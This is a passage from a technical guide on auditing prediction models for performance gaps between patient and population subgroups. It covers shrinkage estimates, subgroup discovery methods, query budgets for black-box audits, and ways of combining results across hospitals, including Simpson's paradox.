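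The largest gap, 70 points, was between combinations of race and insurance. The smallest of those 14 groups had about three true cases, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 102 points, more than any possible gap. Fourteen groups also form 91 pairs, so the largest gap among them would probably be big even if the model worked equally well for everyone. *KAISEN* didn't test these combinations for significance and doesn't treat them as findings. All the patients are simulated, so the results show how such an audit behaves but aren't evidence about real patients.

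### Borrowing information from other groups

Combining characteristics produces tiny groups even in large datasets. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. The sample included 2,689 admissions of women, 620 of women over 80, and 6 of Hispanic women over 80. Auditors often leave such groups out or merge them into "other".

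An alternative is to combine the group's own result with information from everyone else. Hierarchical models do this by assuming that the groups' true results vary around a common average. They pull each estimate towards that average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

Estimate = average + w × (group's own result − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ² / n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between groups, and σ² / n is the variance that chance adds to the group's result. Suppose average sensitivity is 90%, τ is 5 points and σ² is 0.09. If a model finds 60% of a group's 20 cases, w is 0.36 and the estimate is 79%. If it finds 60% of 200 cases, w is 0.85 and the estimate is 65%. A random-effects model similarly pulls each hospital's result towards the average of all hospitals.

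Shrinkage improves estimates on average because extreme results in small groups are often due to chance. But if the model really finds only 60% of the cases in the group of 20, the estimate of 79% reduces a 30-point gap to 11 points. The raw data were strong evidence of a problem, since a model with 90% sensitivity would find 12 or fewer of 20 cases only about once in 2,400 times. That evidence is not apparent from the shrunken estimate, which is based on the assumption that true differences of 30 points almost never occur. An auditor should report the raw result and its interval beside the shrunken estimate, and investigate any group where the two differ greatly.

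Statisticians use the same methods to estimate how well a treatment works in different groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from pairs of identical clinical trials that shrinkage can predict results better than standard estimates. But *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) notes that the bias from shrinkage should be larger for groups that truly differ from the average, which are the groups an audit most needs to find.

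### Modelling the scores instead of the results

In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) fitted a second model, the evaluation model, to the scores that the model being audited gave to people. The evaluation model describes how those scores vary with the true outcome, age, sex, race and other facts such as blood pressure. To estimate the AUROC for older Hispanic women, for example, the auditor uses the evaluation model to generate many artificial scores for ill and healthy women in that group, then calculates the AUROC from those scores. The artificial scores draw on data on older people, Hispanic people and women in general.

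This works only if the evaluation model describes the scores well. A model that only adds an effect of age to an effect of sex can't represent a fault that affects only older women. Miller and colleagues tested this with simulated data on heart disease risk, for which they knew the true performance. In all six versions of the simulation, at least one evaluation model gave more accurate estimates than each group's raw data, especially for small groups. But when combinations of characteristics mattered, the simplest evaluation model did worse than the raw data, even for some larger groups.

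They therefore recommend a check on data that the evaluation model hasn't seen. If a smooth curve fitted to the group's own scores predicts them better than the evaluation model does, the auditor should use the raw result instead. The check caught the failures in their simulation. But a very small group may have too few scores to show that the evaluation model is wrong.

Simpler methods did better in later work. Herlihy and colleagues compared five methods on repeated samples of 5,000 diabetes admissions, treating values calculated from about 74,000 admissions as the truth. Ordinary shrinkage and their own regression method were clearly more accurate than model-based metrics, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The 95% intervals from model-based metrics also contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

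Herlihy and colleagues' method predicts a model's performance for each group from the group's age, sex, race and medical characteristics, and adds a separate term for every exact combination. A penalty keeps these terms small unless the data strongly support larger ones. The intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. However, they were too wide to show whether the model missed more cases in some groups than in others. Herlihy and colleagues rightly describe that result as inconclusive, not as evidence of equal performance.

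Results from other clients can also improve a client's estimates. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for clients who use the same model and share only each group's size and average result, along with an estimate of how much results vary. The method uses these figures to decide what to shrink each client's estimates towards, and by how much. It was tested on a model trained on Californians to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with 50 other US states and territories as the clients. With a tenth of the data, the typical error was half that of the raw results, and the estimates improved for all but two clients. Adding data from even one other client improved the estimates.

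Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases the results "towards *less disparity*". Sharing information between hospitals could add to that problem if one hospital has a fault that the others don't, such as an old scanner used mainly for one group. The other hospitals' good results would then make its gap look smaller than it is.

### Why the worst-looking group may not be the worst

Auditors often rank groups to decide which to help first, but in small groups the ranking can be mostly due to chance. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 20 true cases. There is a 59% chance that at least one group will appear to have a sensitivity of 75% or less. An auditor who picked that group would be studying a problem that doesn't exist, and the group's measured sensitivity would probably improve in the next sample without any change to the model.

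Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, found very unstable rankings of patient groups in hospital data. The study compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using records from more than 250,000 admissions. It ranked 158 groups in one set of about 50,000 patients by a vulnerability index, which combines the difference between the two models' AUROCs with the group's death rate. It then ranked the same groups by the difference in AUROC in a separate set of about the same size. The rank correlation was 0.032, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

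This is weaker evidence about performance gaps than it looks, because the study measured disagreement between two models, not a gap between groups of patients. It also compared the index with only one of its two components, so the rankings would have differed somewhat even with unlimited data. But small samples probably explain much of the instability. Three quarters of the groups defined by one characteristic had enough patients for adequate statistical power, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

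Simulations in the same study show that standard methods can perform badly in small groups. With 25 patients, the procedure reported a difference between the models 61% of the time when there was none. The results became much more reliable at around 200 patients. An auditor can use a ranking to choose which groups to examine further, but should confirm the gap in new data before spending money on a remedy or announcing which group is worst off.

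### How many queries an audit needs

An auditor who can submit cases to a system and see its outputs doesn't have to wait for more people to use it. Measuring selection rates requires no reference labels, and estimating the gap between two groups' rates to within 5 percentage points can take about 770 queries per group. Estimating it to within 2.5 points can take about 3,070 per group.

The uncertainty in the estimated gap also depends on how the auditor divides the queries. Suppose the auditor can make 1,000 queries and the group makes up 5% of the population. A random sample would include about 50 members of the group, and the gap could be uncertain by as much as 14 percentage points in either direction. With 500 queries for the group and 500 for everyone else, the uncertainty would be at most about 6 points.

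In active auditing, the auditor uses earlier answers to choose the next query. Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose the ALeBi algorithm in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. Each query contains one person from each group, and the system's owner returns only the differences between their outputs, which makes the system harder to copy. Halving the tolerable error quadruples the number of queries needed for simple counting, but only about doubles the proven upper limit on the number ALeBi needs.

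That limit holds only if the auditor knows what family of models the system belongs to, and it rises with the family's complexity. Simple counting doesn't require that knowledge, and the number of queries it needs doesn't rise with complexity, so it could take fewer queries for a very complicated system. The auditor could also reconstruct the whole model from its answers and then measure the copy. This too takes more queries as the model gets more complex, and it gives the auditor a model the owner may want to keep secret.

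Companies often resist giving auditors access to a model's internal workings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much that access helps. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, then trained neural networks to estimate each classifier's gap in average predictions between two groups. With larger networks, increasing the number of queries per estimate from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 points, while access to the classifier's internal workings reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the outputs alone.

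The exact figures probably won't apply to real audits, because the classifiers had only five inputs and the networks had been trained on more than a thousand similar classifiers whose gaps were known. An auditor who only counted the outputs of 100 queries, 50 per group, could be wrong by up to 20 points. Still, the results suggest an auditor measuring a gap should usually negotiate for more data before asking for access to the model's internals.

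Querying a system is useful only if the developer returns its real outputs. In another test, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes returned the output for a different person. An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions could detect this no better than chance, but access to the classifier's internal workings helped considerably. Deployers' records of real use offer some protection because they contain the outputs that people received.

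Extra queries also can't replace missing outcomes. If the measure is sensitivity, resubmitting the records of the same 20 ill patients adds no information. The number of true cases that deployers can supply from the smallest group therefore limits the audit, however many queries the developer allows.

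## Finding affected groups that nobody named in advance

Auditors usually compare groups defined by the columns in a deployer's records, such as sex, age and race, but a system may fail people whom no single column identifies. Auditors can instead search the data for groups that the system serves badly, a method researchers call subgroup discovery.

### Gaps that appear only in combinations

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical system that selects only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the system selects half of each sex and half of each race. An audit by race alone or sex alone finds no gap, even though the system rejects every Black woman and every white man.

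Checking combinations of characteristics would reveal the problem, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If the auditor also wants to check groups defined by only some of the ten, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, groups in total, because each characteristic can be required, excluded or ignored. With twenty characteristics, there are about 3.5 billion such groups.

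The records may also lack the characteristic that explains a gap. In chest X-rays, apparent differences between men and women often come from something correlated with sex, such as the tubes and lines visible in the image. If nobody recorded the tubes, an auditor could find a gap between the sexes and look for its cause in the wrong place.

### Auditing every group that a simple rule can describe

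Kearns and colleagues point out that no imperfect system can perform equally well for every possible set of people, because it fails everyone in the set of people it got wrong. They therefore limit the audit to groups that a simple rule can describe, such as any combination of recorded characteristics, and look for the worst gap among them.

Searching for unnamed groups with a performance gap has been proved equivalent to a standard problem in machine learning. To look for a gap in false alarms, for example, the auditor takes everyone without the condition and trains a second model to predict which of them the system wrongly flagged. If a simple rule predicts the false alarms better than chance, the people who fit the rule are a group with a gap.

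Probably no fast method can always find a rule that picks out an affected group, even when the groups are just combinations of characteristics. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice. For example, Kearns and colleagues used fast regression to audit a crime dataset with 18 protected characteristics. But when such a method finds no gap, one may still exist.

The amount of data needed is less of an obstacle, because it grows in proportion to the number of characteristics, not the number of combinations. This is possible because the measure multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. But a 30-point gap in a group that makes up 1% of people then counts as only 0.3 points, so a system could pass while working very badly for a small group.

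Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently proposed a similar standard for predicted risks, called multicalibration. It requires a model to be approximately calibrated in every group that the chosen rules can describe.

### Searching through recorded characteristics

*SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) showed that a computer can often search combinations of characteristics exhaustively without checking each one. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes the steps. The search starts with groups defined by one characteristic, such as all men, and drops any below a minimum size. It scores the rest by size and error rate and keeps a list of the worst. It then tries pairs of characteristics, updates the list, and continues with larger combinations, up to a set number of characteristics.

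The search saves time because adding a condition never makes a group larger. If the minimum size is 50 and there are only 30 women over 80, the search can skip every group within them, such as Hispanic women over 80.

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, adapted this kind of search to AUROC. They score each group as follows:

Score = size^α × balance^β × (overall AUROC − group's AUROC)

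Balance is the number of people with the less common outcome divided by the number with the more common one. The auditor chooses α and β, which set how much size and balance count. This choice mattered a great deal in a test where a model used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

With α and β at zero, one of the two top results was a group of 20 people in their early thirties who had vocational degrees and didn't live with family. The model's AUROC for them was 0, the worst possible. But 19 of the 20 had the same outcome, so the model had ranked only one person wrongly. With α and β at 1, the top result was a group of 5,280 married people, whose AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.83 overall.

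Siegl and colleagues also planted a fault by reversing the model's scores for a group of 54 people, which lowered the group's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.10. The weighted search ranked this group at or near the top, while the unweighted search missed it. Searches based on two other performance measures missed it even with weighting, so a search can miss a serious fault if its measure favours other kinds of group.

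To save time, the search calculates the highest score that any smaller group within a group could reach, and skips those smaller groups if that score is too low. This cut one unweighted search of a large census dataset from about 20 hours to 12 minutes, a speedup of about 100 times, but the unweighted search tends to return tiny groups. With α and β at 1, the search ran about six times faster.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) warns that a high error rate in a group defined by several properties isn't separate evidence that each property explains the errors. The paper used SliceLine to search for the questions that language models get wrong. In one test, the error rate was 88% for questions with two particular properties and 95% for those that also met a third condition.

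### Trees that split where performance differs

A decision tree divides people into groups that don't overlap, while one person can belong to many of SliceLine's groups. The algorithm in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* starts with everyone together. It tries every characteristic and every cut-off, and calculates a score for each possible split:

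Split score = ((performance on one side − performance on the other) / standard error of the difference)²

The algorithm makes the split with the highest score, then repeats the process on each side. This usually produces too many groups, so the algorithm removes branches whose splits score too low after a penalty of 4 per split. For a single split chosen in advance, a score of 4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, but the best of many possible splits will often exceed 4 by chance. The algorithm therefore recalculates the scores on data it didn't use to build the tree, and uses the new scores to determine how much to remove.

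This makes the method cautious. In simulations with 1,000 people and no real gap, it correctly made no split 97.8% of the time. When the model's errors differed across four groups, it found exactly those four only 3.2% of the time. Most of the failures happened because it stopped splitting too early.

The researchers applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The tree could have split on race or sex but used only age and the number of prior offences. Specificity was below 0.3 for people with 15 or more prior offences, and for people aged 37 or under with 7 to 14. It was about 0.9 for people over 37 with three or fewer prior offences. A tool that treats past offences as a sign of risk will flag most people with long records, so the result doesn't show that COMPAS uses those records badly, but it wrongly flagged more than 70%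 of the people in the two low-specificity groups who weren't arrested again within two years.

In data on 48,909 people from a lung cancer screening trial, the tree made no split in 70% of 1,000 runs. The researchers concluded that the risk model's AUROC didn't vary much between groups. Since the method often missed real differences in the simulations, this is only weak evidence that the model works equally well for everyone.

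### Clustering images by their content

An X-ray has no columns to search, and the hospital may have recorded little about the patient. Clustering methods instead group images that have similar computed features. Bissoto and colleagues simplified Domino, one of the best known of these methods, for medical images in two studies.

Their version first uses CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to turn each image into a list of numbers that describes its content. It then adds the prediction of the model under audit and sorts the images into a fixed number of clusters. An image's probability of belonging to a cluster is proportional to:

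P(cluster) × P(image content | cluster) × P(model's prediction | cluster)^γ

The researchers choose γ, which sets how much the model's predictions affect the clusters. The original Domino also used the true diagnoses, but Bissoto and colleagues left these out so that hospitals could assign new patients to clusters before diagnosing them.

Researchers often test such methods by planting groups in the data and checking whether the algorithm finds them. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, counts how many of the ten images most typical of a discovered group belong to the planted one, and measures how much of the planted group the discovered one contains. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the later of the two studies by Bissoto and colleagues, added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, each more often to images of ill patients. The clusters separated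 all four combinations of tag and lines. However, these marks were conspicuous, and real differences between patients can be much subtler.

### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

The main experiment in that study used 223,228 real chest X-rays and a model trained to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The researchers formed 15 clusters using 22,263 of the images and measured performance on another 22,281. Each cluster contained between 223 and 4,354 test images.

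| | 17 recorded groups | 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from everyone else's | 6 | 7 |

The researchers then compared each cluster with the hospital's records to see what its images had in common. Sex, age and race explained little, while the way the image was taken mattered most. X-rays pass from back to front in a posteroanterior (PA) image and from front to back in an anteroposterior (AP) image. The heart looks larger in AP images. PA and AP images rarely fell into the same cluster. The model found 59% of enlarged hearts in images recorded as PA and 46% in those recorded as AP. Support devices such as tubes also characterised several clusters.

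| Cluster | What its images had in common | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, PA images, pacemakers, Pacific Islanders | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| A9 | Positive predictions, women, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| A6 | Unknown | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
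| A4 | Support devices, otherwise unknown | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| A14 | Support devices, otherwise unknown | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

The model was more accurate on cluster A0 than on the whole test set, but it missed about 90% of the enlarged hearts in that cluster. The researchers suggest sending such patients for manual assessment. A hospital shouldn't apply this to all heavy men, because many patients outside the cluster also fit that description. Among all patients with a body mass index above 40, sensitivity was 47%, the same as for patients overall.

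Some clusters remained unexplained. A6 had no strong association with anything in the records. A4 and A14 had similar descriptions, but their sensitivities differed by 24 percentage points. That difference is uncertain, because A4's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 57%, and with 105 possible pairs among the 15 clusters, a large difference in one pair could arise by chance. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes unexplained clusters as a general weakness of such methods, since the groups they find may mean little to clinicians.

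The clusters also depend on the image model. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, four of the 15 clusters were associated with lung disease, compared with none before. A cluster of older patients appeared, in which sensitivity was 17%, but no cluster was associated with body mass index. So the 15 clusters are only one way of dividing the patients, and another analysis could find different problems.

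### How much of the gap the clustering created

The lowest accuracy, 0.61 in A5, is weaker evidence of a hidden group than it seems, because the clustering uses the model's own predictions and A5 consists almost entirely of images the model flagged. Any such cluster will have a sensitivity near 100% and a specificity near zero, however good the model is. Its accuracy is the share of flagged patients who had an enlarged heart.

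The overall figures imply that about 58% of the model's positive predictions were correct. A5's accuracy of 61% is therefore typical of images the model flags. An auditor could have learned this from an ordinary table of true and false positives.

The predictions also help define A9 and A10. Without these three clusters, accuracy ranges from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than for the recorded groups. Sensitivity still varies widely, but clustering by predictions can also produce low sensitivity by grouping images that the model didn't flag. A5 was also the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from everyone else's. Restricting a group to images with similar scores tends to lower its AUROC, so this difference may partly reflect how the cluster was formed.

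The earlier study is consistent with this explanation. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues found larger gaps with clustering than with recorded characteristics throughout, but the gaps also grew as they increased γ. In a set of skin images, accuracy was only 5% for one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. The model must have called almost all the benign lesions malignant, so this too was largely a cluster of positive predictions. Reporting the gaps with γ set to zero would show how much of them comes from the images alone.

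The pacemaker finding is more useful because it suggests a cause that someone can check. After the researchers retrained the model to do better on A10, its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, though, so chance could explain an improvement that small.

### Pockets where the predicted risk is wrong

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this circularity by forming groups without using the audited model's predictions or errors. Each group, called a pocket, contains people whose characteristics predict the outcome in a similar way.

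The researchers form these pockets of similar people by training a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome itself. Two people count as similar if many of the trees put them in the same final branch. An algorithm links each person to the most similar others and divides the resulting network into pockets. This method can blur an error that follows a single strong predictor, so the researchers also make a second set of pockets with a simpler linear method.

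They then fix the rules for assigning people to pockets and apply them to separate data. In each pocket that has enough people and outcomes, they calculate:

Local error = average of (predicted outcome − actual outcome)

They also compare this error between groups, such as Black and white patients in the same pocket. This comparison can distinguish between two causes of a gap. Black patients may be more common in a pocket where the model has high error for everyone, or the model may have higher error for Black patients than for white patients in the same pocket.

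Modenesi and colleagues studied synthetic data based on the health care algorithm that ranked patients by cost. After they converted its scores into predictions of illness, the algorithm predicted an average of 1.35 chronic conditions per patient, close to the actual average of 1.36. But it predicted an average of 0.78 too few for a subgroup of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. This subgroup included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients'. Within it, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients', so correcting the subgroup's average error would still leave a gap between Black and white patients.

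In simulations with planted errors, the method located gaps between groups better than the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. When the error affected everyone in one part of the data, the method beat every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios with the smaller of two error sizes. It did badly when the error depended on a characteristic unrelated to the outcome, because its outcome-based pockets largely ignore such characteristics. A method that learned from the model's own errors did better there. An auditor could reasonably use both methods, provided they confirm any findings on separate data.

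### Confirming a discovered group on fresh data

The worst of many small groups may look worst only by chance, so auditors need one dataset to find groups and another to measure them. Siegl and colleagues compare each discovered group with 1,000 random groups from the second dataset with the same size and balance of outcomes. In a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, their AUROC search returned 100 groups, and none passed this test after correction for false discoveries.

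Fresh data also make the correction less severe. If a search tries 100,000 combinations, a Bonferroni correction on the same data would require a p-value below 0.0000005. An auditor who tests only the five worst groups on new data can use a threshold of 0.01. The rule that defines each group must stay fixed, because adjusting an age cutoff after seeing the new outcomes would start another search.

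Holding back part of one hospital's data for testing helps guard against clusters that arise by chance, but not against clusters that reflect something local, such as the hospital's scanner or the way its staff record diagnoses. Bissoto and colleagues tested their clusters on new images from the same dataset, so their results don't show whether the clusters would perform similarly elsewhere.

A second hospital can check whether the same group is affected without receiving the first one's patient records. The first hospital sends the rule that defines the group, and the second applies it to its own patients and calculates the same measure. The rule may be one sentence if the group is defined by a combination of characteristics, but for a cluster it includes the image model and the fitted clustering algorithm.

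Modenesi and colleagues did something similar with APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. They used data from some hospitals to define pockets of patients, then tested those pockets on data from 44 others. Overall, the score predicted 11.0% mortality, compared with 8.1% observed. In a low-risk pocket containing half of the patients, it predicted 5.4%, more than double the observed 2.4%. In a moderate-risk pocket, predicted and observed mortality were almost equal, at 5.7% and 5.4%, so lowering every prediction by the same proportion would have made the score predict too few deaths there.

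The low-risk result is fairly convincing, since it remained significant under a stricter test that allowed for similarities among patients in the same hospital. The researchers still call the analysis exploratory because they added it after looking at the test hospitals' outcomes. They couldn't test one group of neurological patients, because a single hospital supplied more than a fifth of them. They also couldn't compare Hispanic and white patients, because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in the equivalent of about four hospitals.

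If a gap doesn't appear at the second site, the first result may have been due to chance, or the gap may exist only at the first site. The second site may also have too few cases to detect the gap, because discovered groups, like recorded ones, can be small. In that case, several hospitals may have to test the same group and combine their results.

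## Combining results from several organisations

When several sites contribute data on a group, the result depends on how the auditor combines their figures. Suppose two hospitals use the same model. The model detects 90% of true cases in both groups at hospital 1 and 60% in both groups at hospital 2. Most of group A's cases are at hospital 1, and most of group B's are at hospital 2.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
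|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 0 |
| Hospital 2 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 0 |
| Counts added together | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 630 of 1,000 (63%) | 24 points |

Within each hospital, the model misses the same share of cases in groups A and B. If an auditor adds the two hospitals' counts, the model misses 37% of group B's cases and 13% of group A's, a gap of 24 points. Averaging the two hospitals' gaps instead gives a gap of zero.

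### Adding counts, averaging gaps or fitting a model

Adding the counts gives the same result as one large hospital that held all the records. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, recommend it for auditors who each test the same language model on their own private inputs. Each auditor shares four numbers, which are the number of inputs from each group and the number of those that received a positive decision. The gap in selection rates is then:

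Gap = (all positive decisions for A / all inputs from A) − (all positive decisions for B / all inputs from B)

In one test, 20 auditors checked how a model classified online comments. The middle 90% of their separate estimates of the gap between groups spanned 14 points when their inputs were similar and 181 points when their inputs differed greatly. In the second case, many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Averaging the estimates doesn't solve this problem, because it gives every auditor equal weight in both groups, even if an auditor has few inputs from one of them. Adding the auditors' counts gives the exact gap in the combined data. This result matches the gap for everyone the system serves only if the auditors' inputs together represent those people, which Biswas and colleagues assume.

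The auditor can instead calculate the gap at each site and average the results:

Average gap = Σ w_k × (S_Ak − S_Bk)

S_Ak and S_Bk are the model's sensitivities for groups A and B at site k, and the weights w_k add up to 1. Each comparison is within a single site, so a site where the model does badly for everyone doesn't create a gap. A site that has cases from only one group can't contribute.

The third option is a statistical model with a separate effect for each site. A common choice is logistic regression:

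log(p / (1 − p)) = h_k + g × (1 for group B, 0 for group A)

Here p is the chance that the system finds a case, h_k is the general level at site k, and g is the gap between groups within sites. In the example, h_k differs between the hospitals and g is zero. The auditor can add age or severity of illness to the equation. But g describes a ratio of odds, so the same g means different gaps in percentage points at different hospitals. A value of g that lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80% at one hospital lowers it from 60% to 40% at another. The auditor should therefore convert the result into percentages for each site.

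### Splitting the gap into two parts

The gap from the added counts is the sum of a within-site part and a between-site part:

Total gap = Σ b_k × (S_Ak − S_Bk) + Σ (a_k − b_k) × S_Ak

a_k is the share of group A's cases that are at site k, and b_k is the share of group B's. The within-site part, on the left, compares the two groups at the same site. The between-site part, on the right, measures how much group A gains from having more of its cases at sites where the system works well. The formula is exact because Σ b_k × S_Ak appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the example:

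Within sites: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

Between sites: (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.90 + (0.1 − 0.9) × 0.60 = 0.24

If both groups were spread across the hospitals in the same proportions, a_k would equal b_k everywhere and the between-site part would be zero.

The split depends on which group's case shares the auditor uses as weights. Suppose the system found only 40% of group B's cases at hospital 2, but still found 60% of group A's. The total gap would be 42 points. With group B's shares as weights, 18 of those points are within sites, because 90% of group B's cases are at the hospital with the gap. With group A's shares, only 2 points are within sites. Group B's shares are the better choice when group B is the worse served, because the within-site part is then the additional share of group B's cases that the system would find if each hospital served group B as well as it serves group A.

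A within-site gap gives the developer a stronger reason to examine the system than a between-site gap does, because both groups had the same system version, threshold and staff. The cause may still lie outside the model if, for example, nurses take less reliable readings from one group. The developer may also be responsible for a between-site gap, since the model may do badly at hospital 2 because the developer trained it on data from places like hospital 1.

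Hospital 2 could audit itself and correctly find no gap. But it misses 400 cases, 360 of them in group B. If it raised its sensitivity to 90% for everyone, it would find 300 more cases, 270 of them in group B, and the overall gap would disappear. The hospital has good reason to do this even if it never learns about the gap. Overall, patients in group B are almost three times as likely as patients in group A to have their illness missed, and the cause makes no difference to the harm they suffer.

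In practice, patient groups can be spread very unevenly across health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At thresholds that found 60% of cases, the model raised false alarms in 4% to 6% of hospital stays without sepsis at two health systems, Emory and MetroHealth, and in 12% to 17% at the other two. Emory and MetroHealth accounted for 92% of Black patients' stays without sepsis but only 55% of white patients'. Even if each system had the same false alarm rate for both groups, adding the counts from all four systems would give a false alarm rate of about 5.7% for Black patients and 8.9% for white patients.

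After finding that a model does worse at one site than another, organisations still have to find out why. *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis* (2021) divides the difference in performance among possible causes. In a study of models that detect collapsed lungs, the make-up of the patient population and features of the images accounted for up to 60% of the difference between sites.

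### When the combined result reverses

The two parts of the gap can have opposite signs. Suppose the system did slightly better for group B than for group A at both hospitals, finding 92% of group B's cases at hospital 1 and 65% at hospital 2, with group A's figures unchanged. With the two hospitals' counts added together, the system would still find 87% of group A's cases and 68% of group B's. The within-site part would be −4.7 points and the between-site part 24 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

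In a famous case, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied in autumn 1973. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) shows figures for some departments, and women had the higher acceptance rate in all but two of them. The numbers of men and women applying differed between departments, so women could do as well as men in most departments and still do worse overall.

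The separate rates don't prove that the university treated women fairly. For example, it may have provided too few places in the subjects that women chose. Similarly, a developer can't dismiss a gap just because it disappears within each hospital.

Adding counts across organisations can also hide gaps. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, imagine a system that approves loans only for men at one bank and only for women at another. If the banks are the same size and each has equal numbers of men and women, men and women have the same overall approval rate. Averaging the two banks' gaps doesn't help, because a 100-point gap in favour of men cancels a 100-point gap in favour of women. The auditor would see the problem only by looking at each bank separately.

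### What auditors can learn from clinical trials

Statisticians face a similar choice when they combine clinical trials to find out whether a treatment works better for some patients than others. *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments* (Fisher, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed trials of a scheme that sent stroke patients home early with support, to find out whether having a carer at home changed how much the scheme shortened hospital stays.

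They first averaged the results across trials separately for patients with and without a carer, then compared the two averages. This comparison showed the scheme saving 2.2 fewer days for patients with a carer than for those without. When they instead compared the two groups within each trial and averaged the differences, the scheme saved 6.6 more days for patients with a carer. Neither result was statistically significant. Every patient in one large trial, in Montreal, had a carer, so in the first method that trial affected only the average for patients with a carer.

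In *Subgroup comparisons within and across studies in meta-analysis*, Panaro, Röver and Friede (2025) used seven trials of steroids for COVID-19 to compare the treatment's effect on the odds of death in patients on invasive ventilation and in other patients. The effects differed by a factor of 1.93 when they averaged each group across trials before comparing, and by a factor of 3.86 when they compared the groups inside each trial first. The two methods agree if each group makes up the same share of every trial. Otherwise, Panaro and colleagues recommend using the same trial weights for both groups, which also makes the methods agree. An auditor combining results from several sites can likewise use the same site weights for both user groups.

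Using only each site's overall result is riskier still. Suppose the two hospitals reported their overall sensitivities, 90% and 60%, and the share of their cases from group B, 10% and 90%. A straight line through those two points implies that the system finds 94% of group A's cases and 56% of group B's, a gap of about 38 points, even though neither hospital has a gap between the groups. Researchers call this ecological bias. Fisher and colleagues warn that it can also affect statistical models fitted to everyone's records at once, unless the models separate comparisons within trials from comparisons between trials. Including a separate effect for each site, as in the equation above, separates them.

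Fisher and colleagues recommend using only comparisons within trials. When researchers combine trials to learn how a treatment affects a kind of patient, differences between the trials get in the way. In an audit, however, differences between sites may be part of the harm, as they are for group B. The auditor should therefore use the within-site gap to look for causes and the counts added across sites to describe what happened to people.

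### Measuring how much the gap varies

An average within-site gap can conceal large differences between sites. The usual way to measure them is a random-effects model, which Debray, Damen and colleagues (2017), in *A guide to systematic review and meta-analysis of prediction model performance*, recommend for combining studies of a prediction model. It assumes that each site has its own true gap:

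Observed gap at site k = true gap at site k + chance error with variance s_k²

True gap at site k = μ + local difference with variance τ²

Here μ is the average gap across sites, s_k is the standard error of site k's result, and τ is the between-site standard deviation. The model estimates μ by weighting each site as follows:

w_k = 1 / (s_k² + τ²) and μ = Σ (w_k × observed gap) / Σ w_k

The standard error (SE) of μ is √(1 / Σ w_k). The auditor can also calculate a 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true gap at another, similar site would lie:

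Prediction interval = μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

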